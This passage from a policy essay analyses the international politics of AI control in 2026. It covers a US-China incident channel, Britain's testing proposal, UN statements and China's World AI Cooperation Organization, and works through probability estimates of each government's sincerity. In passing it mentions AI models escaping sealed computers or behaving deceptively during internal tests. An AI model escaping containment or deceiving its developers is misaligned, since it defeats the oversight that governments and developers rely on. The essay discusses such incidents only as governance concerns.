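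A year without a notice is also evidence, because a serious partner stays silent in 60 percent of quarters and an unserious one in 95 percent. It lowers the estimated probability that the partner is serious from 30 percent to about 6 percent.

If incidents occur in one quarter out of twenty, a silent year lowers the estimate only to 27 percent, since there was probably nothing to report. The number of tests depends on the definition of an incident. A channel reserved for catastrophes might never carry a message, and both governments could praise it for years. A duty to report near misses would soon show whether a government was using the channel.

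A cynical government could report harmless mishaps and hide serious ones. If it sent notices about 60 percent of its incidents, one notice would raise the estimated probability that it is sincere only to 36 percent. The most convincing notice is therefore one about an accident that the other side could not have discovered. Such a notice is also the riskiest to send, because it exposes a weakness and may show what an unreleased model can do.

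The US-China AI dialogue raises, on a smaller scale, the problem that Coe and Vaynman found in arms inspection. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026), former American officials argued in July that the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. A Chinese official who reads this has a reason to say little, even if Beijing wants the dialogue to succeed.

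The public can see whether a government has prepared to send notices, even though it cannot see the notices themselves. The United States can warn China about an escaped model only if the company that built it tells the US government first. California passed a law in 2025 requiring large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office. A similar federal requirement, with a deadline and a named office to receive the reports, would show that the administration expected to use the channel. The United States could adopt it without China's consent and without revealing any secrets.

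### Britain's testing proposal

Britain holds the 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes the United States and China, and has proposed using it to seek agreement on common testing of advanced AI. This is much less than an international agency. Britain has some standing to propose common testing because it hosted the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, and its government's AI Security Institute has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic with the companies' agreement.

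In February 2025, Britain and the United States both declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. Britain said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance. This refusal makes Britain's interest in a practical testing scheme more believable, because it shows that Britain does not endorse every international text it is offered.

Britain would give up little under the proposal, however. The companies with most to lose from a common test are American and Chinese, and British ministers would gain influence from a scheme that drew on their institute's expertise. Parliament could make one concession by requiring Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, to submit its models to the institute before release. The governing Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to bring in binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but had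 not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. Applying the common test at home by law, before asking others to accept it, would be much stronger evidence of sincerity than chairing a meeting about it.

The American refusal is also weakest on testing. Bessent said he expected to compare testing methods with China, and Britain wants common methods. British officials could ask Washington to share one specific test, such as whether a model can break out of a sealed computer, and to run it on one American and one foreign model. If Washington refused, it would be harder to attribute the refusal to a dislike of global bureaucracy.

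### The UN secretary-general, a candidate and the IAEA's director

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has put the most pressure on governments. On 16 September he warned that isolated and unverifiable voluntary pauses would not solve the problem, and that slowing AI when risks grow too great would take "more than good intentions" (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, he asked states to develop a framework within a year, with independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). He suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). The next day he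 told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held their makers to account (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

Guterres has no models or chips to give up, so there is little reason to ask whether he would carry out an offer. His term also ends on 31 December 2026, long before the deadline he set. The deadline can still be useful to others, who can ask a government what it has done a year after endorsing it.

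The Barbados summit called for more investment in AI capacity in poorer countries, and participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips. Poorer countries responded similarly to Eisenhower's offer, wanting reactors more than controls on used fuel. A framework that needs their support may provide chips and postpone oversight.

AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) reported that in September a candidate to succeed Guterres called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons. Campaign statements usually carry little risk, but this one carried some, because the United States can veto any candidate in the Security Council and its president rejected global regulation six days later. The candidate may also have been seeking votes in the General Assembly, where the idea has more support.

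Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), opposes global control of AI, although some advocates want an "IAEA for AI". He told the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti in July that algorithms are so complex that it is almost impossible to understand what is happening in Russia, China and the United States, let alone govern it all together. He prefers a practical approach based on some common criteria, with officials working with the leading companies to obtain minimum guarantees, as the IAEA does with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation.

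Grossi's doubts deserve weight because he knows better than almost anyone what inspectors can and cannot find out. But he also had a personal interest, since Argentina had nominated him for secretary-general in November 2025 and he too needed to avoid an American veto. His objection is stronger against supervising algorithms than against counting the chips that run them, because chips are physical objects made by a few companies. The comparison with Rosatom leaves out the Russian state, which owns the corporation and has signed an agreement with the IAEA. No state owns OpenAI or Anthropic, and the American government, which could sign for them, has said that it will not.

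## China's AI governance initiatives and the World AI Cooperation Organization

The Chinese government asked for more global regulation of AI, which the American government rejected. Since October 2023 the Chinese government has issued a Global AI Governance Initiative, sponsored a UN resolution, published an action plan and founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. On 9 November 2026 a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that China had taken the lead in ratifying WAICO's founding agreement and that this showed its "sincere" wish to get the organization going, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

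Guo was probably right, but WAICO is an organization for cooperation, so Beijing can support it wholeheartedly without giving anyone else control of Chinese models.

### From an initiative to an organization

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at a Beijing forum on the Belt and Road, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. The initiative called on countries to keep AI under human control and to test systems according to their risk. It also opposed using technological monopolies and coercive measures to hold other countries back, clearly referring to the American restrictions on advanced chips that had begun a year earlier. It supported talks at the UN about an international institution to govern AI, which is probably the closest Beijing has come to offering international control. Two weeks later, China signed the declaration of the Bletchley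 Park summit, which acknowledged that the most capable AI might do catastrophic harm.

China's diplomacy then focused more on access to AI. In July 2024 a conference in Shanghai adopted the *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, 2024), which endorsed both safety and development in general terms. That year the UN General Assembly also adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution by consensus. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) describes the resolution as connecting AI with sustainable development and national sovereignty. China and Zambia also chair a group of about eighty countries and UN bodies that promotes training and infrastructure for developing countries.

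In July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, presented a thirteen-point action plan and proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The plan covered safety, computing infrastructure and data standards, and called the UN the "main channel" for governance. Ma Zhaoxu, a senior foreign ministry official, said that WAICO would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join (Outlook Business, *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*). For almost a year, no country formally announced that it would join (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*).

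On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, with Guterres attending. Eight more signed at the end of the month, and Guo counted 38 founding members in November. By then the 2023 idea of a UN institution to govern AI had given way to an organization that Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026) describes as "operating outside the UN system".

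### What the agreement contains

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, reviews the agreement's main articles. WAICO's four aims are to develop human-centred AI that is available to everyone, to cooperate in an open and non-discriminatory environment, to narrow the gap between countries that have the technology and those that lack it, and to address AI's risks together. The organization may deal only with civilian AI.

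Under the agreement, WAICO will match members that need AI with suppliers, help members build skills, and encourage joint research and open-source software. It will also align members' strategies, rules and technical standards, promote global governance in step with the UN, and work with other international organizations. The listed functions do not include inspection, licensing or limits on what anyone may build. Risk is one of the four aims, but none of the functions is specifically about it. Members could choose to address it when they align their rules.

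The table compares WAICO with the two nuclear bodies that people usually have in mind when they call for international control of AI.

| Power | Authority proposed in 1946 | International Atomic Energy Agency | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own or manage dangerous facilities | Yes | No | No |
| License dangerous work | Yes | No | No |
| Inspect | Yes | Yes, under agreements with each state | No |
| Report violations to the Security Council | Yes | Yes | No |
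| Help members obtain the technology | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All members sit on the Council, which takes the decisions and elects a chairperson, and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council needs two thirds of the members for a quorum and tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, two thirds of the members present and voting can carry a decision. With 38 members, the quorum would be 26, and 18 votes would be enough if only those 26 attended and all of them voted. (Magliveras calculates that 13 votes would have been enough with the original 29 members, but two thirds of a quorum of 20 is 14.)

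China has one vote and no veto under these rules. This is a small concession, even though the Soviet Union refused to give up its veto in 1946, because a veto protects a state from decisions that could hurt it, and WAICO's functions do not include telling a member what to do with its laboratories.

The agreement places few obligations on China. As a member, it must pay annual contributions, which the Council will set using the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. The Council may also consider members' level of development. WAICO can accept money from companies, individuals and other governments if the Council approves, and it can earn revenue from joint projects. A member must give at least a year's notice before leaving and still owes any unpaid contributions. China also hosts the headquarters, which costs money but gives it influence over the staff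 and the agenda.

The agreement will enter into force after three ratifications. The standing committee of China's legislature approved it on 6 November, according to the text of its decision in Beijing Daily. Magliveras worries that an organization starting with three members would hardly be multilateral, and that its future would be in doubt if few others joined.

WAICO most resembles Atoms for Peace, which also promised developing countries help with a new technology. But the IAEA's inspections grew out of its duty to ensure that its help was not used for military purposes, and WAICO's functions include no such duty. WAICO's Council may create subsidiary bodies, so members could set up a group to test AI systems without amending the agreement, but no member would have to submit anything to it.

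WAICO looks like a sincere offer of cooperation, since China has signed and ratified its agreement, provided its headquarters and promised money for training. But it does not offer international control of AI, and other governments cannot find out by joining whether China would accept limits on its own AI.

### Concern for access and safety

China says it wants poorer countries to benefit from AI and everyone to be safe from it. Xi called WAICO an answer to the call of the Global South, a loose name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative and said that a handful of countries or companies must not govern AI.

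The best evidence for this explanation is that developing countries have in fact had few places to ask for help with AI. Guey, Bougault and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, scored fifteen AI agreements and bodies from 0 to 2 on how much they emphasize closing the divide between countries (*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, 2026). None of the eight Western-led ones scored 2, and six scored 0.

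Policy Circle's *China's AI strategy is built for the world beyond America* reports that Xi also offered developing countries 5,000 places in training courses and seminars over five years, along with cooperation centres for Africa, Latin America and South-East Asia. If the places were split evenly among the other 37 founding members, each could send about 27 people a year. China can easily afford this help, which could do a good deal for a small country's ministry but would not turn the country into a producer of advanced AI.

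The evidence of concern for safety is thinner. Guey and colleagues also gave each text an emphasis of between 0 and 1 on several principles and combined them as

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety).

WAICO's proposed design scored +2, tying with a statement by the BRICS group of emerging economies for the highest score in the set. The European Union's AI Act scored −2. Because the first bracket cannot exceed 3, WAICO's score means that rights and safety together received at most 1 out of a possible 2. The researchers scored WAICO from speeches and plans, before the agreement existed, and they warn that founding statements tend to be broad, but the agreement's list of functions is consistent with the score.

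Beijing may care about AI safety even though it neglects the subject in WAICO. China signed the Bletchley declaration, and in September 2026 Xi agreed to the incident channel with the United States. The Chinese government may think dangerous AI is a matter for the two countries that can build it, and that an organization of 38 mostly poorer members is the wrong place to discuss it.

### Leadership among developing countries

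Basu, a doctoral researcher at Leiden University, thinks Beijing wants to rewrite global AI rules to suit a state that controls information. On this reading, WAICO's members would agree on positions in Shanghai and then vote for them at the UN. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 reaches a similar view in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments from the Slovak research institute CEIAS. Caster argues that China does not need WAICO to replace existing bodies, as long as officials who meet and train there come to treat Chinese practice as normal.

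Even friendly accounts partly support this. Soon after Li's proposal, Xu (2025) called it "a geopolitical signal" in *China's WAICO proposal and the reordering of global AI governance*, a commentary for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN.

SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists the 37 countries that had signed on to WAICO by the end of July. Sixteen are in Asia (including Russia), thirteen in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe (Belarus, Serbia and Georgia). No member of the European Union signed, and neither did the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea or Canada, so China is the only signatory with companies close to the frontier of AI.

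Any state, including Western ones, may apply to join. Officials from 102 countries and international organizations attended the conference that followed the signing, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Western governments that want membership to depend on shared values were unlikely to join an organization that does not require them, so their absence is better evidence about them than about China.

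The developing countries that did not join are more informative, because the offer was aimed at them. India, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria, Egypt and Mexico are missing from SESEC's list. So is Thailand, although Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service reports in *Beijing Offers Countries of the Global South an Alternative* (2026) that its prime minister attended the conference. In May Basu wrote that developing countries used Chinese AI but had not endorsed the institutions Beijing proposed. Two months later 29 countries endorsed one, so that judgement is partly out of date. But many governments that would welcome cheap AI apparently saw drawbacks in joining, or too little benefit.

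A state can seek leadership and still make a sincere offer. If it wants followers, it has to give them something, and it will lose them if the promised training courses and data centres never arrive. But this motive gives China little reason to accept limits on its own companies, because its partners are not asking for any.

### Pressure on American controls and companies

Some observers think the main target is the United States. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that spreading Chinese rules and standards would lower barriers for Chinese AI exporters and raise costs for their American competitors. In the CEIAS collection, Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, describes a commercial version of this challenge. American laboratories charge a premium for models that customers can only rent, while Chinese laboratories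 such as DeepSeek and Moonshot publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download and run it. If enough of the world adopts these Chinese models, American companies lose customers and pricing power.

The texts offer some support. The 2023 initiative attacked coercive restrictions on technology, Li warned of an AI monopoly when he proposed WAICO, and the agreement calls for a "non-discriminatory" environment for AI development, which suits a country under export controls. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarizes an analysis by a Chinese research institute that openly contrasts an inclusive Chinese path with a competing American one of export controls and exclusive blocs.

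WAICO is a weak means of getting the chip controls lifted, because the United States is not a member and the organization cannot order anyone to sell chips. It can at most embarrass Washington in front of countries that Washington has shown little interest in pleasing. The commercial motive is more plausible because Chinese companies can gain from WAICO whatever the American government does.

China also may not accept the standard behind its own charge of discrimination. In April 2025, during a dispute over American tariffs, it restricted exports of seven rare earth elements, metals that manufacturers need for powerful magnets and electronics. Beijing had a reason for doing so, as Washington has for withholding chips. But since China uses such restrictions itself, it is objecting to being subject to them rather than to the principle.

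WAICO's matching service should soon give better evidence of what Beijing wants. If it puts a Kenyan hospital in touch with an American, Indian or French supplier when theirs is the best product, Beijing cares about access even when it gains no business. If every supplier turns out to be Chinese, critics will have a stronger case. Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, suspects that WAICO is mostly a container for projects China was already running with individual countries.

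### How Beijing treats its own laboratories

China can limit AI at home without any other country's consent, and it has regulated its AI companies earlier and more firmly than the United States has. Rules in force since August 2023 require companies whose public chatbots could influence opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules also require the chatbots to uphold "core socialist values".

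These duties are binding and can delay a product, but they mainly protect the state from what a chatbot might tell the public. They exempt systems that a company builds but does not offer to the Chinese public. That exemption would cover the systems involved in the accidents that frightened Altman and Amodei in 2026, which were being tested internally. The State Council, China's cabinet, included a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not for 2025.

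In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed voluntary commitments on more serious dangers, promising to test their models and be more open about safety. As with similar promises by American companies, the signatories can drop these when keeping them becomes inconvenient.

Beijing could turn such promises into binding obligations more easily than Washington could. *China's AI Policies* (2026), a survey of the two countries' rules up to May 2026, finds that the Chinese central government coordinates its AI companies more actively than the American government does. An American president who agreed to international limits would face lawsuits and a divided Congress, while a Chinese leader would face much less resistance. If Beijing offered limits and then failed to apply them, it could therefore hardly blame its companies.

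Open-weight releases are the most visible thing China's laboratories give the world. They are good evidence of willingness to share, but they count against willingness to accept control, because neither the company nor any international body can recall published weights, and anyone with enough computing power can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Blablová mentions studies that found some leading Chinese models easier to trick into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones. A government preparing for international control of the most capable systems would at some point want developers to stop releasing such systems openly.

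China has given only some of the details about WAICO that people have asked for. The organization's founding agreement is public and specific enough for Magliveras to criticize its voting rule. In June, Guey and colleagues had complained that nobody had defined who would pay or make decisions. The agreement settled who decides but left the scale of payments to the Council. When a reporter asked in November for more detail about China's ratification, Guo answered with general remarks about consultation and shared benefits.

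Much less is public about the laboratories. No WAICO function entitles a member to ask what another member's companies are building. Foreign governments can learn about China's most capable unreleased models only from company disclosures, their own intelligence services and, perhaps one day, reports Beijing sends through the incident channel. The United States has no duty to tell foreigners about its laboratories either, but American companies have let in outside evaluators and published reports on their own accidents. A comparable Chinese report on an escaped or deceptive model would be a notable change.

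### When the offerer is behind

When Baruch and Eisenhower made their offers, the United States led in nuclear technology. China is slightly behind the United States in AI, so it has no lead to give up by offering to internationalize control. Wong and Fedasiuk write that the United States keeps its lead in the most capable systems, while García Herrero thinks recent Chinese models approach the same quality at a fraction of the price.

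Suppose Sudmark is 10 points, or four months, behind Norland and proposes a ceiling of 110 points, like the one in the example of two AI companies. The table shows what happens over a year.

| | Norland without the ceiling | Sudmark without the ceiling | Norland with the ceiling | Sudmark with the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 90 | 100 | 90 |
| Month 4 | 110 | 100 | 110 | 100 |
| Month 8 | 120 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
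| Month 12 | 130 | 120 | 110 | 110 |

By the end of the year Norland has given up 20 points of progress and Sudmark 10, and Sudmark has closed the gap. If Sudmark cares mostly about its position relative to Norland, it would gain from this ceiling even if it thought AI was perfectly safe. The proposal is therefore weak evidence that Sudmark is worried about AI.

The offer may still be sincere, since Sudmark has a good reason to carry it out. The difficulty comes in the eighth month, when Sudmark reaches the ceiling. Until then it could not break the limit, so Norland could learn nothing from its compliance. After that, Sudmark could take the lead by cheating. Like the Baruch Plan, the ceiling would give the country that proposed it the gains first and the burdens later. Norland should insist that inspectors be at work before Sudmark catches up.

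Sharing also costs the runner-up less. Suppose Norland could earn 100 by renting out its model and would lose that income by publishing the weights. Sudmark's slightly worse model would earn only 10 in the same market, but publishing it would bring influence and customers for other products worth 15, so Sudmark publishes. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Sudmark believes in sharing. If 95 percent of runners-up that believe in sharing would publish, and 80 percent of those that don't would also publish, seeing Sudmark publish raises the observer's estimate only to about 34 percent.

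García Herrero points out that openness costs Chinese companies money. When anyone can use a model's weights for free, the company that trained it struggles to charge for it, and investors have marked down Chinese technology shares even as the models improved. The companies and their shareholders bear this loss, while Xi gains the diplomatic credit. Observers should watch whether Chinese laboratories release models they could sell at a premium. Early signs suggest they would not. In 2025 Alibaba published most of its Qwen models but offered the largest, Qwen3-Max, only as a paid service.

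In 1946 the Soviet Union, like China in AI today, was behind when Gromyko proposed that the United States destroy its bombs before anyone agreed on inspection. But his convention would have disarmed the leader, while WAICO takes nothing from American companies. China is also already giving other countries its AI technology, whereas the Soviet Union had no bomb to give up.

An offer from the runner-up in AI can still be worth taking seriously. The runner-up may fear AI even more than the leader does, because it expects the leader to have the most dangerous systems first. But the leader should not count something as a sacrifice if the runner-up would have wanted it anyway.

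### Acts that would cost Beijing something

Beijing could agree to a limit on the speed of AI development instead of a ceiling. A government that only wanted to catch up would refuse, because a speed limit lengthens the leader's lead. China has little reason to accept such terms while it is short of chips, and Amodei's proposal to coordinate with China while keeping the export controls comes close to them. A Chinese counteroffer to accept a slower pace in return for a measured easing of the controls would be stronger evidence of sincerity than another action plan.

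China could stop its companies from publishing the weights of any model that passes a danger threshold, such as being able to break out of a sealed computer or help an amateur make a virus. This would hurt the diplomatic campaign that WAICO belongs to, because free models are the best thing China has to offer its partners, but a government whose first concern was safety would lose little by it. If 40 percent of governments that are serious about limits would take this step, and only 5 percent of other governments would, then seeing China take it would raise an observer's estimate that China is serious from 30 to 77 percent. Seeing China ratify WAICO's agreement would raise the estimate only to 31 percent, assuming that perhaps 95 percent of serious governments and 90 percent of others would have done the same.

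China's government could extend its 2023 rules to unreleased models and require laboratories to report serious accidents to a named office. It could do both without a foreign agreement, and the office would then also have reports to send through the channel with Washington.

China could let experts from Brazil or Malaysia, both members of WAICO, examine one of its most capable models before release, under the same conditions that it would ask American companies to accept. This would be a convincing sign of sincerity because the testers would learn a good deal about what Chinese laboratories can do. Counting the chips in Chinese data centres would reveal even more, including how well American controls are working, and Washington could use the count to tighten them. Coe and Vaynman showed that an honest state may refuse weapons inspections that reveal too much, so a refusal to allow a chip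 count would be weak evidence that Beijing is insincere. Refusing to let a friendly country test one model would be harder to excuse, because the test would reveal less.

Other governments can also test whether Beijing's offer is sincere. The Council may grant observer status to any non-member, so Britain, which wants common tests for AI, could apply and propose a WAICO working group to run one of its tests on a British, a Chinese and an American model. Britain would risk little, since observers owe no contributions under the agreement as Magliveras describes it, and it could leave if the group achieved nothing. Faced with the proposal, China would have to either block a safety measure inside its own organization or have its laboratories hand over a model.
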